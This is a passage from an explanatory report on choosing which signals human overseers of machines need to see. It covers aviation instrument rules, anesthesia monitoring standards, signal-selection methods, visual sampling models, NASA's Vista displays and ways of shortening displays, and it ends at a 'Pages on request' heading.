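The team argued longest about whether to have a list at all. Most members preferred a rule that stated objectives, but they expected it to cause confusion at first and to need a lot of guidance. They compromised by keeping the list but letting a manufacturer leave out any item if it showed that the remaining indications supported the operating procedures, the safety assessments and the maintenance instructions. To drop an oil reading, for example, the manufacturer would have to show either that no hazard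 to the aircraft required the crew to know about that reading, or that the crew would learn of the hazard in another way.

As of June 2026, the FAA had not adopted the compromise, and the text of section 25.1305 still dated from 2004. It requires the thrust indicator to show a change in thrust caused by any engine malfunction, damage or deterioration, although the AIA team had reported that certified designs did not strictly meet this requirement.

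In practice, regulators do not apply the old wording literally. The FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014) takes the speed of an engine's N2 rotor as an example. Manufacturers originally met the requirement with a dial that was always visible. Crews used it to start the engine, sometimes to set power, to keep the rotor within its limits and to notice gradual deterioration. Digital controls now keep the speed within limits, monitoring programs detect the deterioration, and the display can show the reading when something is abnormal. The FAA therefore no longer considers a permanent dial necessary, so manufacturers may be able to display the reading only part of the time. Under this reasoning, something else has to take over each of the dial's uses.

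According to the AIA team, European and Canadian certification produces the same aircraft with less paperwork, because those regulators interpret the list of required instruments by its purpose. The FAA interprets the list as people understood it when gauges were mechanical, so American certification tends to need formal findings that a modern display is as safe as the instrument named in the rule.

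### Small aircraft without a list

For small aircraft, the FAA removed the list of required instruments from its design rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) still named items such as a fuel quantity indicator for each tank and an oil pressure indicator for each engine. The section that replaced the list, 23.2615, *Flight, navigation, and powerplant instruments* (2016), requires the aircraft's systems to give the crew member who sets or monitors a parameter the information needed to do so in each phase of flight. The crew member must be able to monitor the parameter and see its trend as needed to operate the airplane.

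The display must include limitations, "unless the limitation cannot be exceeded in all intended operations". The task team made a similar argument about large engines. If a control system prevents the engine from overspeeding, the pilot doesn't need a mark showing where overspeed begins. But the manufacturer has to be right about "all intended operations" and about what happens when the control system fails. The section separately requires that, when a display combines several parameters, information essential for continued safe flight and landing still reach the crew in time after any single failure or probable combination of failures.

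Although designers of small aircraft start from the information the pilot needs, a separate operating rule in the Code of Federal Regulations still lists required instruments. The rule prohibits flying most powered aircraft with standard certificates unless they carry these instruments or FAA-approved equivalents. For daytime visual flight, the list includes an airspeed indicator, an altimeter, a magnetic direction indicator and a tachometer for each engine. Pilots can check the cockpit against this list before takeoff.

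### What anesthesiologists must monitor

The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Standards for Basic Anesthetic Monitoring* (1986) begin with a person. Qualified anesthesia staff must be in the room throughout, because a patient's condition can change rapidly. They must continually evaluate four things, which play much the same role as a reactor's safety functions. In the version that the society reaffirmed in December 2020, before a further amendment in October 2025, the main requirements were:

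| Function | Required monitoring |
|---|---|
| Oxygenation | An oxygen analyzer with a low-level alarm when an anesthesia machine delivers general anesthesia; for all patients, a quantitative measure of blood oxygen, such as pulse oximetry |
| Ventilation | Exhaled carbon dioxide under general anesthesia and under moderate or deep sedation, with some exceptions; an audible disconnection alarm when a ventilator is breathing for the patient |
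| Circulation | A continuous electrocardiogram; blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes; under general anesthesia, also a continual check such as feeling the pulse |
| Temperature | Monitoring when staff intend, expect or suspect a significant change |

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually on a finger, that shines light through the tissue to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. In addition to covering the screen, the standard requires staff to be able to hear the oximeter's low-oxygen alarm and its tone, which changes pitch with the reading, so an anesthesiologist looking at the patient can hear the oxygen level fall.

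The society also distinguishes between "continuous", which means without interruption, and "continual", which means repeated regularly and frequently. The electrocardiogram must be continuous, while most of the other checks are continual. OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Standards for Basic Anesthetic Monitoring*, a summary updated in September 2025, describes all four functions as needing continuous monitoring, which is stricter than the 2020 standard's wording.

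In extenuating circumstances, the responsible anesthesiologist can waive many of the requirements, including pulse oximetry, and should record the reason in the patient's notes. The society does not allow waivers for the ventilator's disconnection alarm or the presence of qualified staff. The standards apply to all anesthesia care, with no exemption for automatic medical controllers.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists has expanded its list of required monitoring by turning recommendations into requirements. Its original standard (American Society of Anesthesiologists, 1987) stated that clinical signs such as the patient's color "may be adequate" and only encouraged pulse oximetry and carbon dioxide measurement. The society made oximetry mandatory from 1990. *ASA Amends Monitoring Standards to Make End-Trial CO 2 More Specific* (Eichhorn, 1999) reported a new requirement to monitor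 exhaled carbon dioxide during general anesthesia through a face mask. *The Latest ASA Mandate* (Weaver, 2011) described the extension of this requirement to moderate and deep sedation.

### The pulse oximetry trial

The main trial of pulse oximetry appeared three years after the society made oximeters mandatory. Moller and colleagues (1993), in *Randomized Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry in 20,802 Patients*, assigned surgical patients in Denmark to care with or without an oximeter. Staff who had the monitor diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often. They recorded signs of insufficient blood flow to the heart in 12 patients, compared with 26 in the group without it. But 10 percent of the patients with an oximeter and 9.4 percent of those without had at least one complication after surgery, and the researchers found no reduction in deaths.

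The 19-fold difference arose because staff without an oximeter missed most episodes of low oxygen, not because the monitored patients had more of them. The trial therefore gave good evidence that the signal helps people notice a problem, but no evidence that noticing it reduced complications overall.

That was a weak reason to drop the requirement. The standard's stated objective is to ensure adequate oxygen in the blood, and the trial showed that anesthesiologists are poor at judging this by eye. The trial's 20,802 patients were also too few to detect an effect on rare disasters. If oximetry prevented one death in every 10,000 operations, the monitored group of roughly 10,000 patients would have had about one death fewer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Across millions of operations, the same effect would save hundreds of lives. The trial neither showed such a benefit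 nor ruled it out, and a clip on the finger does the patient little harm. The same result would have been a much stronger argument against requiring a monitor that was costly, invasive or prone to false alarms.

### Accidents, tasks, experts and trials

Aviation relies most on accident history, as the nuclear rules did after Three Mile Island. Accident history can reveal combinations of events that designers hadn't imagined. However, the AIA team's 79 events can't show how often the same engine displays helped a crew respond correctly, because flights that end well rarely appear in the record. Accident history also provides little information about a new type of machine.

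Task analysis, the basis of section 25.1302, can justify a signal before any accident has shown the need for it, but it depends on the designer having thought of the right tasks. Expert consensus is faster, and it brought oximeters into operating rooms before trial results were available. However, it can also preserve a mistake that the experts share, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists states that following its standards cannot guarantee any particular outcome.

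A randomized trial is the only one of these methods that directly compares people who have a signal with similar people who don't. Anesthesia suits such trials because hospitals treat many thousands of similar patients. Airlines can't remove altimeters from randomly chosen planes to see whether more of them crash, so aviation has to test displays in simulators and measure errors instead of deaths. The Danish trial suggests that medicine has a similar problem, because the harm that most justifies a monitor may be too rare to measure in a trial.

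As in the nuclear guides, a fixed list is easier to check than a performance rule. It also guarantees a minimum that a manufacturer under pressure can't argue away, and it lets a pilot who changes aircraft find the main instruments in the same places. A performance rule is better when the machine or the overseer's job has changed. It can require a signal that no one thought to list, and it lets a designer replace six confusing messages with one useful alert.

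The anesthesia standard and the AIA team's proposal both keep the list as a default and allow exceptions, as long as whoever leaves out a signal gives the reason.

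## How to work out which signals an overseer needs

A designer who wants to leave a signal off an established list needs a reason, and the designer of a new kind of machine may have no list. In both cases, someone has to work out which signals are needed by studying the machine and the overseer's job. Three methods can help: task analysis starts from the overseer's decisions, the abstraction hierarchy starts from the machine's purpose and physics, and control-loop analysis starts from the actions that could cause harm.

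These methods can easily produce more candidate signals than one person can watch, and two mathematical models help narrow them down. One estimates how much viewing time a set of gauges will take. The other estimates how much a decision would improve if the overseer saw a signal that the display currently leaves out.

### Three methods and a heated tank

For example, an overseer might monitor a tank that supplies a factory with hot water. Water comes in at 20 °C through a valve, an electric element heats it to 60 °C, and a pump sends it out. An automatic controller adjusts the valve and the element to keep the water level and temperature steady. The overseer can take over from the controller, close the valve, stop the pump or switch off the element. The element burns out if it runs above the waterline, and an overheated or overflowing tank can scald people.

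In a task analysis, the analyst lists the overseer's tasks, then the decisions each task involves, then the information each decision needs, and finally the signals that provide this information. To decide whether to switch off the element, for example, the overseer has to know whether the water is too hot and whether it still covers the element, so the display must show temperature and level. The overseer also has to judge whether the factory is getting enough water, so the display must show the outflow too. Working in this order keeps the analyst from displaying whatever the sensors happen to measure.

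Hill, Polzin and colleagues (2023), in *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System*, used a task analysis to design displays for Fermilab's particle accelerators. They divide a shift operator's work into five tasks: learning the current state of the system, watching the beam for violations, finding the equipment responsible, diagnosing what change would help, and acting. They recommend an overview that operators can read at a glance, with more detailed displays below it arranged by task. For this version of the guide, they interviewed only control-room operators. The specialists whom operators consult about difficult repairs may need different information about the same equipment, so a list of signals from a task analysis applies only to the job studied.

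A task analysis also covers only the tasks that someone thought of. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design around 1990, largely to help operators with events that no designer had anticipated. In this method, the analyst describes the machine itself in an abstraction hierarchy, which has five levels, from the machine's purpose down to its physical parts. Each level describes how the machine achieves what is described in the level above.

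| Level | In the tank | Signals it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Supply the factory with water at 60 °C | Outflow, water temperature |
| Physical laws | Conservation of mass and energy | Level, inflow, outflow, heater power, temperatures of the incoming and stored water |
| General functions | Filling, heating, storing, pumping | Mostly the same flows and heater power |
| Components | Valve, element, pump | Valve position, element current, pump speed |
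| Physical form | Size, layout and condition | Mainly fixed facts, such as the height of the element |

The level of physical laws adds the most. Suppose the tank starts to leak. The controller keeps refilling and reheating it, so temperature, level and outflow, the three signals from the task analysis, all look normal. But 0.12 liters a second are flowing in and only 0.10 are reaching the factory, a loss of 72 liters an hour. The energy doesn't balance either. Heating the incoming water by 40 °C takes about 20 kilowatts, and the water that reaches the factory carries away only about 17.

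If the tank were not leaking and the inflow meter read too high, the heater would draw about 17 kilowatts and the energy would balance. An overseer who can see both balances can therefore tell a leak from a bad meter (ignoring the heat that escapes through the walls), even if the designer never thought of either fault. Under ecological interface design, the display should also let the overseer see such balances without mental arithmetic. Researchers have compared such displays with conventional ones in experiments.

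In a control-loop analysis, the analyst looks at what a controller, whether a person or a program, has to know for each action to be safe. The best-known version is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For every control action, the analyst works out how harm could follow if the controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. In the tank:

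- Switching on the element is dangerous if the water doesn't cover it, so the overseer needs the level.
- Leaving it on is dangerous if the water is already too hot, so the overseer needs the temperature.
- Switching it off helps only if the current really stops, so the overseer needs the measured heater power. The position of the switch shows only the command, which was the flaw in the relief valve indicator at Three Mile Island.
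- Closing the valve or stopping the pump also calls for a measurement of what the equipment did.
- Taking over from the automatic controller is dangerous if it's unclear who is in charge, so the overseer needs to see the control mode.
- All of these judgments fail if a sensor has stopped updating, so the overseer needs the time of the last valid reading.

The three lists overlap less than one might expect for such a simple machine:

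| Signal | Task analysis | Abstraction hierarchy | Control-loop analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Water level | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outflow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inflow | No | Yes | No |
| Temperature of incoming water | No | Yes | No |
| Measured heater power | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measured valve position | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pump speed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Control mode | No | No | Yes |
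| Time of last valid reading | No | No | Yes |

Another analyst would get somewhat different lists. For example, including the task "find out why the tank is using more water" would have added the inflow to the first column. The methods differ mainly in what they make hard to forget. Task analysis gives the shortest list and ties every signal to something the overseer does. The abstraction hierarchy is the best of the three at catching unforeseen faults in the plant, but it gives little information about who or what is controlling the plant. Control-loop analysis covers the controller and the sensors, but here it missed the leak.

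It therefore seems wise to use more than one method for a dangerous machine. But combining methods raised the number of signals for a single tank from three to ten. A real plant has hundreds of such components, so the combined list could be longer than one overseer can watch.

### How many gauges one person can watch

In 1950, Paul Fitts and his colleagues published a study of where pilots looked during instrument landings. They took the number of glances at an instrument as a sign of its importance. The psychologist John Senders wanted a theory that would predict the glances and found it in communications engineering. Eisma (2021) reconstructs his reasoning in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*.

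The bandwidth of a signal, W, is the highest frequency it contains, so a needle with a low bandwidth moves slowly. By the sampling theorem, someone who reads a signal slightly more than 2W times a second can reconstruct everything it did between readings. If each look lasts D seconds, the gauge takes up this share of the overseer's viewing time:

share of viewing time = 2 × W × D

A gauge with a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz, whose fastest component completes a cycle in 20 seconds, needs one look every ten seconds. If each look lasts 0.4 seconds, the gauge takes 4% of the viewing time. Ten such gauges take 40%, and 25 take all of it.

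Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, turned this into a test for instrument panels. The designer estimates the share for a proposed gauge, adds it to the total for the existing ones, and installs the gauge only if the sum still fits within the time available. They also let the length of a look depend on how precisely the overseer has to read:

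D = K × log₂(A / E) + C

Here A is the typical size of the signal's swings, E is the error the overseer can tolerate, K is the time needed to take in one bit of information, and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes and settling on the gauge. Halving the tolerated error adds K seconds to every look. An overseer who must read exact values can therefore watch fewer gauges than one who needs only a rough reading.

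Senders tested the theory by asking people to watch a bank of dials with randomly moving needles and press a button when a needle crossed a mark. He had only five participants in each experiment. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial version with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. The last column of this table gives the straight line that best fits the number of looks at a dial of bandwidth W:

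| Experiment | People | Dials | Sum of bandwidths | Looks per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders, four dials | 5 | 4 | 1.20 Hz | 0.05 + 2.44W |
| Senders, six dials | 5 | 6 | 1.20 Hz | 0.18 + 0.61W |
| Eisma and colleagues | 86 | 6 | 1.20 Hz | 0.20 + 0.64W |

In all three experiments, people looked more often at faster dials, and the replication closely matches the original. The rate was close to the theoretical 2W with four dials but not with six. Based on the line fitted to the replication, people looked at the slowest dial (0.03 Hz) more than three times as often as the theory requires, and at the fastest (0.48 Hz) only about half as often. They caught roughly half of the crossings.

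The bandwidths in the four-dial and six-dial experiments add up to the same total, so the formula gives the same workload for both if looks have a fixed length. But people behaved very differently in the two experiments, so having more dials must matter in some way that the formula leaves out. Senders suggested that people forget what the slow dials showed and go back to check.

The formula's result also depends on how long each look lasts. At 0.3 seconds, a typical time for the eyes to rest on one spot, the six dials would take 72% of the viewing time. In the replication, the average look ranged from about 0.39 seconds on the slowest dial to 0.59 on the fastest, which raises the total to about 125%. Because look length can determine whether the display seems manageable or impossible to keep up with, a designer should measure how long people take to read the actual gauges before relying on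 the result.

People don't look at regular intervals, either. Eisma and colleagues found that participants were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its needle was near the mark as when it was 45 degrees away. Fast needles also drew their eyes. Senders had expected something like this, and compared the overseer to someone trying to read beside a swimming pool while a baby crawls on the grass. How soon the reader looks up again depends on how active the baby is, but also on how close it was to the water at the last look and which way it was heading. Layout mattered too, as participants came closer to the theoretical rates when the fast dials were in the middle of the bank than at the edges.

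Several of the model's assumptions limit what a designer can do with it:

- **The overseer reconstructs the whole signal.** Senders and colleagues point out that most people in real jobs only check whether a value is within limits. If it's far from its limit they can safely wait longer, so 2W may be too many looks.
- **The looks never collide.** Two gauges can need attention at the same moment, and one of them has to wait. Overseers can therefore miss events even when the total is well below 100%.
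- **Looking is the whole job.** The formula leaves no time for thinking, talking to colleagues or operating the controls.
- **The signals are unrelated.** If two readings normally move together, a look at one says something about the other, and adding up their shares overstates the work.
- **The bandwidth stays the same.** In an accident, slow readings can become fast ones. If the ten gauges in the example sped up from 0.05 to 0.15 Hz, they would take 120% of the viewing time instead of 40%.

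The example therefore doesn't justify installing 25 gauges. The model is more useful for rejecting a display that is clearly too busy. It can't help with choosing which gauges to remove, because it gives the same score to a gauge that warns of an explosion and one that shows the room temperature if they move at the same speed.

### What a hidden signal is worth

A designer choosing among signals needs to know what each one contributes to the overseer's decisions. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013, first presented in 1995) proposes a measure called the expected value of revealed information (EVRI), which is the expected improvement in the overseer's decision if the display reveals a hidden signal. Horvitz and Barry developed it for flight controllers at NASA's Mission Control in Houston, who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If something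 went wrong while an engine was firing, continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, but stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean.

The method requires a computer that already receives every reading. It also requires a model that turns readings into probabilities of faults, and a score, or utility, for each combination of action and fault. Write E for the signals on display, e for the hidden signals that the display might add, and "all" for everything the computer receives. The state of the machine, h, is either one of the possible faults or no fault, and Σ means a sum over all the possible states. The calculation has three steps:

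1. Find the best action for someone who sees only E. This action, A(E), is the one with the highest value of Σ p(h | E) × u(action, h), where p is the probability of each state and u is the score.
2. Work out how good that action really is, using all the readings: V(E) = Σ p(h | all) × u(A(E), h).
3. Do the same with the extra signals on display, and subtract: EVRI = V(E + e) − V(E).

Suppose an overseer must choose between halting and continuing. Halting scores 80 if there is a fault and 60 if there isn't. Continuing scores 0 with a fault and 100 without one. The displayed signals imply a 5% chance of a fault, but the full data imply 90%.

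| Action | Score with a fault | Score without | Expected score at 5% | Expected score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 80 | 60 | 61 | 78 |
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 95 | 10 |

An overseer who sees only the displayed signals will continue, since 95 is more than 61. Given the full data, continuing is worth only 10, so an overseer who sees those data will halt, which is worth 78. Revealing the full data is therefore worth 78 − 10 = 68.

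The usual calculation of the value of information averages over what a test might show, because nobody has run the test yet. Here the computer already has the hidden readings and only has to decide whether to show them to the overseer, so it can recalculate EVRI from moment to moment. An engineer designing a fixed display would instead have to average EVRI over the situations the overseer might face.

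Basic EVRI ignores the time it takes to read the data. The net version, NEVRI, makes each score depend on the time t(E) that the overseer needs to review the displayed data, so u(action, h) becomes u(action, h, t(E)). Suppose reading the extra data delays the halt and lowers its score with a fault from 80 to 70. Halting is then worth 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 69, and the net value of showing the data falls to 69 − 10 = 59. Hiding the data would be better only if the delay lowered the score of 80 to below about 4.4, because in this example a wrong decision lowers the score far more than a slow one. With a smaller difference between the actions' scores or a faster-moving fault, hiding the data could easily be the better choice.

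Both versions also assume that the overseer draws the right conclusion from whatever is on the screen. The third measure, the expected value of displayed information (EVDI), replaces this ideal overseer with a model of a real one:

EVDI = Σ p(a | E + e) × U(a, E + e) − Σ p(a | E) × U(a, E)

In this formula, p(a | E) is the probability that the user takes action a after seeing E, and the sums run over the possible actions. U(a, E) is the expected score of that action, given all the readings and the delay from reviewing E. Suppose trainees who see only the displayed signals always continue, and 60% of those who see the full data halt. If we ignore the delay, the extra data are worth 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 10 − 10 = 40.8 to a trainee, compared with 68 to an ideal overseer. EVDI can also be negative if the trainee would have made the right choice anyway and the extra numbers only cause delay or confusion.

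To get these probabilities, Horvitz and Barry asked experienced trainers to model what trainees believe. The trainers found it easiest to start with the expert model and delete the distinctions a trainee wouldn't know about. Predicting actions from those beliefs was harder, since people don't reliably choose the option with the highest expected score. This takes a lot of work. Horvitz and Barry preferred EVRI for live operations, where only experts made the decisions, and thought EVDI more promising for training.

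Searching for the best display also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to compare combinations of signals, and twenty optional signals allow more than a million. Scoring signals one at a time is faster, but it can undervalue signals that are useful only together and signals that duplicate each other. At Three Mile Island, the staff needed both the outlet temperature and the pressure to tell that the pipe held superheated steam. If neither reading changes the decision by itself, a program that adds signals one at a time will give both a score of zero. If two thermometers always agree, removing either one doesn't affect the decision as long as the other stays, so a program that removes signals one at a time will also score each at zero. A designer who removed both because of those scores would lose the temperature altogether.

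### Vista at Mission Control

NASA and its contractor Rockwell started the Vista project in 1991 to apply ideas like these. Until then, the Shuttle's propulsion controllers had worked from a cluttered main screen that covered two large maneuvering engines and three sets of small thrusters. To see trends, they had to request separate screens of numbers.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*, Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues describe the first prototype. Each propulsion system had its own panel in a fixed position. When the probability that an engine was normal fell below a threshold, its panel expanded to show more detail, and the program listed the possible faults both by likelihood and by how harmful a delay would be.

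The next version, Vista-II, went into service in 1993 and covered the maneuvering engines. Barry, Horvitz and colleagues describe it in *Vista Goes Online*. A belief network, which is a map of how faults and readings influence each other's probabilities, updated the probability of every fault whenever a reading changed. The network included sensor failures, so a low pressure reading could point to a leak or a bad gauge. The program then ranked four possible actions: continue the burn, stop it, or switch to one of two backup configurations. The scores for this ranking came from a survey of all the flight controllers responsible for monitoring these burns.

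When no fault was likely, the controller saw a short summary of the diagnosis. The program replaced the summary with the full list of faults when the probability of a fault exceeded a threshold that the controller could set. Controllers could override the program and open any display from a menu.

The evidence that Vista worked is thin. Horvitz and colleagues report that the propulsion team reviewed the prototype enthusiastically. Barry and colleagues write that the probabilities and scores worked extremely well in rigorous tests, but they give no results. Horvitz and Barry mention laboratory validation and enthusiastic users. None of the three papers compares the speed, errors or missed faults of controllers using Vista with those of controllers using the old screens. The users' enthusiasm counts for something, because the controllers knew the job well and could have rejected the system,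 but people can like a display that doesn't improve their decisions.

Vista-II, the version Mission Control had in service, is also weaker evidence for EVRI than it may seem, because it was simpler than the system in the formulas. It chose its displays by the probability of a fault, not by the value of revealing a signal. Horvitz and Barry had put EVRI into a prototype of the next version, Vista-III, where it highlighted important data in color. They expected NASA to certify that version within a year.

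### Signals that score zero

EVRI's main weakness is that, by definition, it gives a value of zero to any signal that doesn't change the best action, however much the signal changes the overseer's understanding. In the halt-or-continue example, halting becomes the better choice once the chance of a fault passes one in three. If the full data had implied a 30% chance instead of 90%, the overseer would still do best to continue, so EVRI would be zero and a program that relied on it alone would not show the data. Yet the chance of a fault would be six times what the overseer believed, and most people in charge of an engine would want to know that.

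One problem is that the model has only two actions. A third could be slowing down to inspect the engine, which scores 75 with a fault and 85 without. With this option, continuing is still best at a 5% chance of a fault, but at 30% inspecting is worth 82 and continuing only 70, so the same data are now worth 12. A score of zero may therefore mean only that the designer forgot something the overseer could do. The calculation also covers only the present decision. It leaves out the value of helping the overseer prepare for the next one and keep up the knowledge needed to disagree with the computer.

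A wrong model is worse because it can hide the signal that would reveal the error. The computer uses the same model to calculate both the probabilities on the display and the supposedly complete ones. If the actual fault isn't in that model, its probability is zero, and no reading can raise it. The program will then attribute strange readings to a fault the model does include, perhaps a broken sensor. After that, those readings no longer affect the choice of action, so the calculated value of showing them drops to zero.

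At Three Mile Island, which had no such program, the station manager similarly saw no further use for the thermocouple readings from above the core. A display program based on his beliefs would have hidden those readings.

Vista-II carried a related risk because controllers could set a probability above which the program stopped updating its diagnosis. Barry and colleagues had a sensible reason for this, since some faults are easiest to recognize at the start and later resemble something else. But if the frozen diagnosis was wrong, later evidence couldn't correct it.

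Horvitz and Barry acknowledge that their models may be incomplete or inaccurate, and they wanted future systems to assess their own confidence. A set of readings that is improbable under every fault in the model would be a useful warning sign, and the program could respond by showing more data instead of less. They also describe more cautious ways to use the scores. The program can highlight valuable signals and leave the rest visible, or it can always show a core set of signals and use EVRI only to add others. A bad score would then leave a valuable signal without highlighting, or require the overseer to take an extra step to call it up.

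The core should include signals that can reveal faults nobody has listed. In the heated tank, these are the inflow, the outflow and the heater power. A program whose model doesn't include a leak might score all three at zero, but an overseer who can see them will still notice that more water is entering the tank than leaving it.

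## Ways of showing fewer signals

A designer with more signals than one person can watch has five main ways to shorten the display.

| Method | What goes in | What the overseer sees | What the overseer loses | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | All the candidate signals | The signals the designer kept | The rest, and any hint that they exist | Only a missing signal would have revealed the fault |
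| Composite indicator | Several signals and a formula | One value or status | The separate inputs | A bad input spoils the result, or the formula hides an extreme value |
| Part-time display | A signal and a condition for showing it | Nothing until the condition is met | The trend up to that point | The condition never triggers |
| Pages on request | Many signals sorted into pages | One page at a time | Whatever is on the other pages | The overseer doesn't think to look, or gets there too late |
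| Alarm filtering | A stream of alarms and a rule or model | The alarms that pass | Suppressed or low-ranked alarms | The filter hides the alarm that mattered |

Most real displays combine several of these methods. For example, a safety parameter display system leaves out nearly all of the plant's measurements, merges temperature and pressure into a subcooling margin, and often puts the supporting detail on other pages.

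### Omission and decluttering

Leaving a signal off the display requires no software that could fail. But it also gives the overseer no cue, because a screen without a hydrogen reading looks the same whether the hydrogen concentration is safe or explosive.

Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 25-11B on electronic flight displays, if the crew may still need information that has been displaced from a shared screen, they must be able to retrieve it before the need becomes urgent. Permanently omitting information usually fails this test unless a nearby instrument also shows it. At Three Mile Island, technicians had to take test equipment to the cabling to recover the high thermocouple readings.

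Designers can also hide signals temporarily, which pilots call decluttering. For example, if an airplane rolls or pitches to an unusual attitude, the attitude indicator may automatically hide everything except what the pilot needs to recover. The 2014 circular recommends that designers consider this, but it doesn't list what must stay on the screen.

In July 2026 the FAA proposed adding a limit on what decluttering can remove. Under its draft Change 1, decluttering should not remove failure messages, flags or comparative monitoring alerts that relate to the required flight instruments, as long as the reading they refer to is still on the primary flight display. A comparative monitoring alert tells the pilots that two sources for the same reading disagree. The FAA calls the change an editorial clarification, but the principle applies well beyond cockpits. A display that keeps a reading should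 also keep any warning that the reading may be wrong.

The draft came out on July 9, and comments were due by August 6, according to ARSA's *Final Documents/Your Two Cents* (2026), a trade association's monthly list of aviation rules. By November 27 it was no longer on the FAA's list of open drafts, *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*. The FAA doesn't appear to have issued a final version, so the 2014 wording still stands. Both versions are guidance, and a manufacturer can propose another way to comply with the underlying regulations.

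### Composite indicators

The subcooling margin is a good composite to examine because the formula is so short:

subcooling margin = boiling point at the measured pressure − core exit temperature

The boiling point, which engineers call the saturation temperature, comes from standard tables. Here are three illustrative states of a pressurized-water reactor, with pressures in pounds per square inch (psi):

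| State | Pressure | Boiling point | Core exit temperature | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 2,250 psi | 653 °F | 603 °F | 50 °F |
| Boiling | 1,000 psi | 545 °F | 545 °F | 0 °F |
| Low pressure, still liquid | 1,000 psi | 545 °F | 495 °F | 50 °F |

The water could warm by 50 °F before boiling in the first state, at 603 °F, but it is already boiling in the second, at 545 °F. An operator who watched only the temperature might mistake this drop for good news, an error the composite prevents.

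The first and third states have the same margin, but the plant in the third has lost more than half its pressure. The operators may be cooling it down on purpose, or it may be leaking. They can't tell which from the margin, so they need the pressure trend.

Once boiling starts, the margin stays near zero while the water boils away, so operators also need the level reading. The margin becomes clearly negative only when uncovered fuel heats the steam further.

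The computed margin also hides errors in its inputs. Suppose the pressure gauge on the reactor in the second row reads 1,200 psi when the actual pressure is 1,000. The computer looks up a boiling point of 567 °F and displays a margin of 22 °F for water that is already boiling. The size of the error in the margin depends on the state of the plant. A gauge that reads 50 psi too high adds only about 3 °F to the margin at normal pressure, but about 19 °F at 200 psi. An operator would have to know the steam tables quite well to allow for that.

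Designers must also choose which temperature to use. Suppose 51 of 52 core thermocouples read 500 °F and one reads 800 °F, at a pressure of 1,000 psi. Using the average gives a comfortable margin to boiling of 39 °F, while using the highest reading gives −255 °F. The odd reading could come from a blocked fuel assembly or a broken sensor, and the operator can't tell which from either result. Using the highest reading is more cautious, but a single bad sensor can then make the display useless, and operators may learn to ignore it. Showing the spread of the inputs next to the result and marking any outlier can avoid much of this trouble.

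Alerts can also be composites. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consideration for Alerting* (2013), a compilation of FAA guidance, describes "collector messages", which replace several alerts with one. Designers should use them when the combined fault requires a different procedure from the separate faults. Losing two hydraulic systems, for instance, calls for different steps than losing one. The merged message identifies the correct checklist for the crew, which the individual messages don't.

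### Part-time display and the quiet cockpit

A part-time display shows a required parameter only when it is needed, called up or out of limits. The idea goes back at least to the FAA's *AC 25-11* (1987), which had a section on full-time and part-time displays. Under the current circular, a manufacturer that wants to take a required parameter off permanent display should demonstrate that the result is as usable and functional as a full-time display. The FAA gives six criteria to consider:

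- Safe flight doesn't require continuous display of the parameter in all normal phases of flight.
- The parameter appears automatically in the phases that require it, when its value is abnormal, or when it would be relevant during a failure.
- The crew can call it up by hand without disturbing other required information.
- If it fails to appear when required, the consequences, including any compounding effects, still meet the safety regulations.
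- Its appearance doesn't clutter the display unacceptably, even if several parameters pop up at once.
- If the crew might not notice the new parameter, an alert or other announcement accompanies it.

The first criterion excludes attitude, for example, because pilots must be able to monitor it all the time. The fourth is the most demanding, because it requires the manufacturer to analyze the display logic as safety equipment. A part-time gauge needs a working sensor and screen, as a permanent one does, but it also depends on the software that decides when to show it.

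Even when that software works perfectly, the crew can't see how a reading changed before it appeared. Suppose an engine's oil pressure is normally 60 psi, the display shows it only below 25, and a leak lowers it by 1 psi a minute. A pilot with a permanent gauge has 35 minutes to notice the decline before the part-time display would show it. A designer can recover some of that time by also triggering the display on the rate of change, but it will then appear more often when nothing is wrong.

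The circular has separate advice for pop-ups such as terrain and traffic displays. If the crew dismisses one, it should not reappear until a new condition or event triggers it. This prevents repeated interruptions, but the designer has to decide whether the same hazard getting worse counts as a new event. If several pop-ups need the same space, the system should rank them by how critical they are.

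The quiet cockpit, or dark cockpit, extends part-time display to the status of whole systems. Airbus describes it as a standard feature of its aircraft, with lights on the overhead systems panel that come on only where the crew has to act. In a presentation to regulators and airlines, Airbus (2017) said a panel without white lights means "System is set" and "Fit to fly". FlightGlobal's *Airbus cockpit/control milestones* mentions the philosophy in connection with A300 airliners that Garuda Indonesian Airlines received in 1982. The principle applies to the systems panel, and the main flight instruments stay on.

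On a panel that stays dark while systems are healthy, one lit button is much easier to find than one amber light among fifty green ones. But an unlit button can also mean that its light, sensor or wiring has failed.

The more reliably a warning light detects a fault, the more a dark panel should reassure the crew. Suppose a fault is present on one flight in 1,000 and the light misses 1% of those faults. A dark light then lowers the chance of the fault to about 1 in 100,000. But if the sensor can't detect the fault, the chance is still 1 in 1,000, and the panel looks the same. Testing the lights helps with burned-out bulbs and broken wires, but not with faults the sensor can't detect.

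The display equipment can also check itself. In a cockpit system that KLM UK Training describes, the switches for the units that generate the display symbols are normally dark and show an amber "FAULT" if an internal test detects a failure. American nuclear regulators were less willing to rely on an empty screen and wanted operators to have a continuous display of the plant's safety status.

### Pages on request

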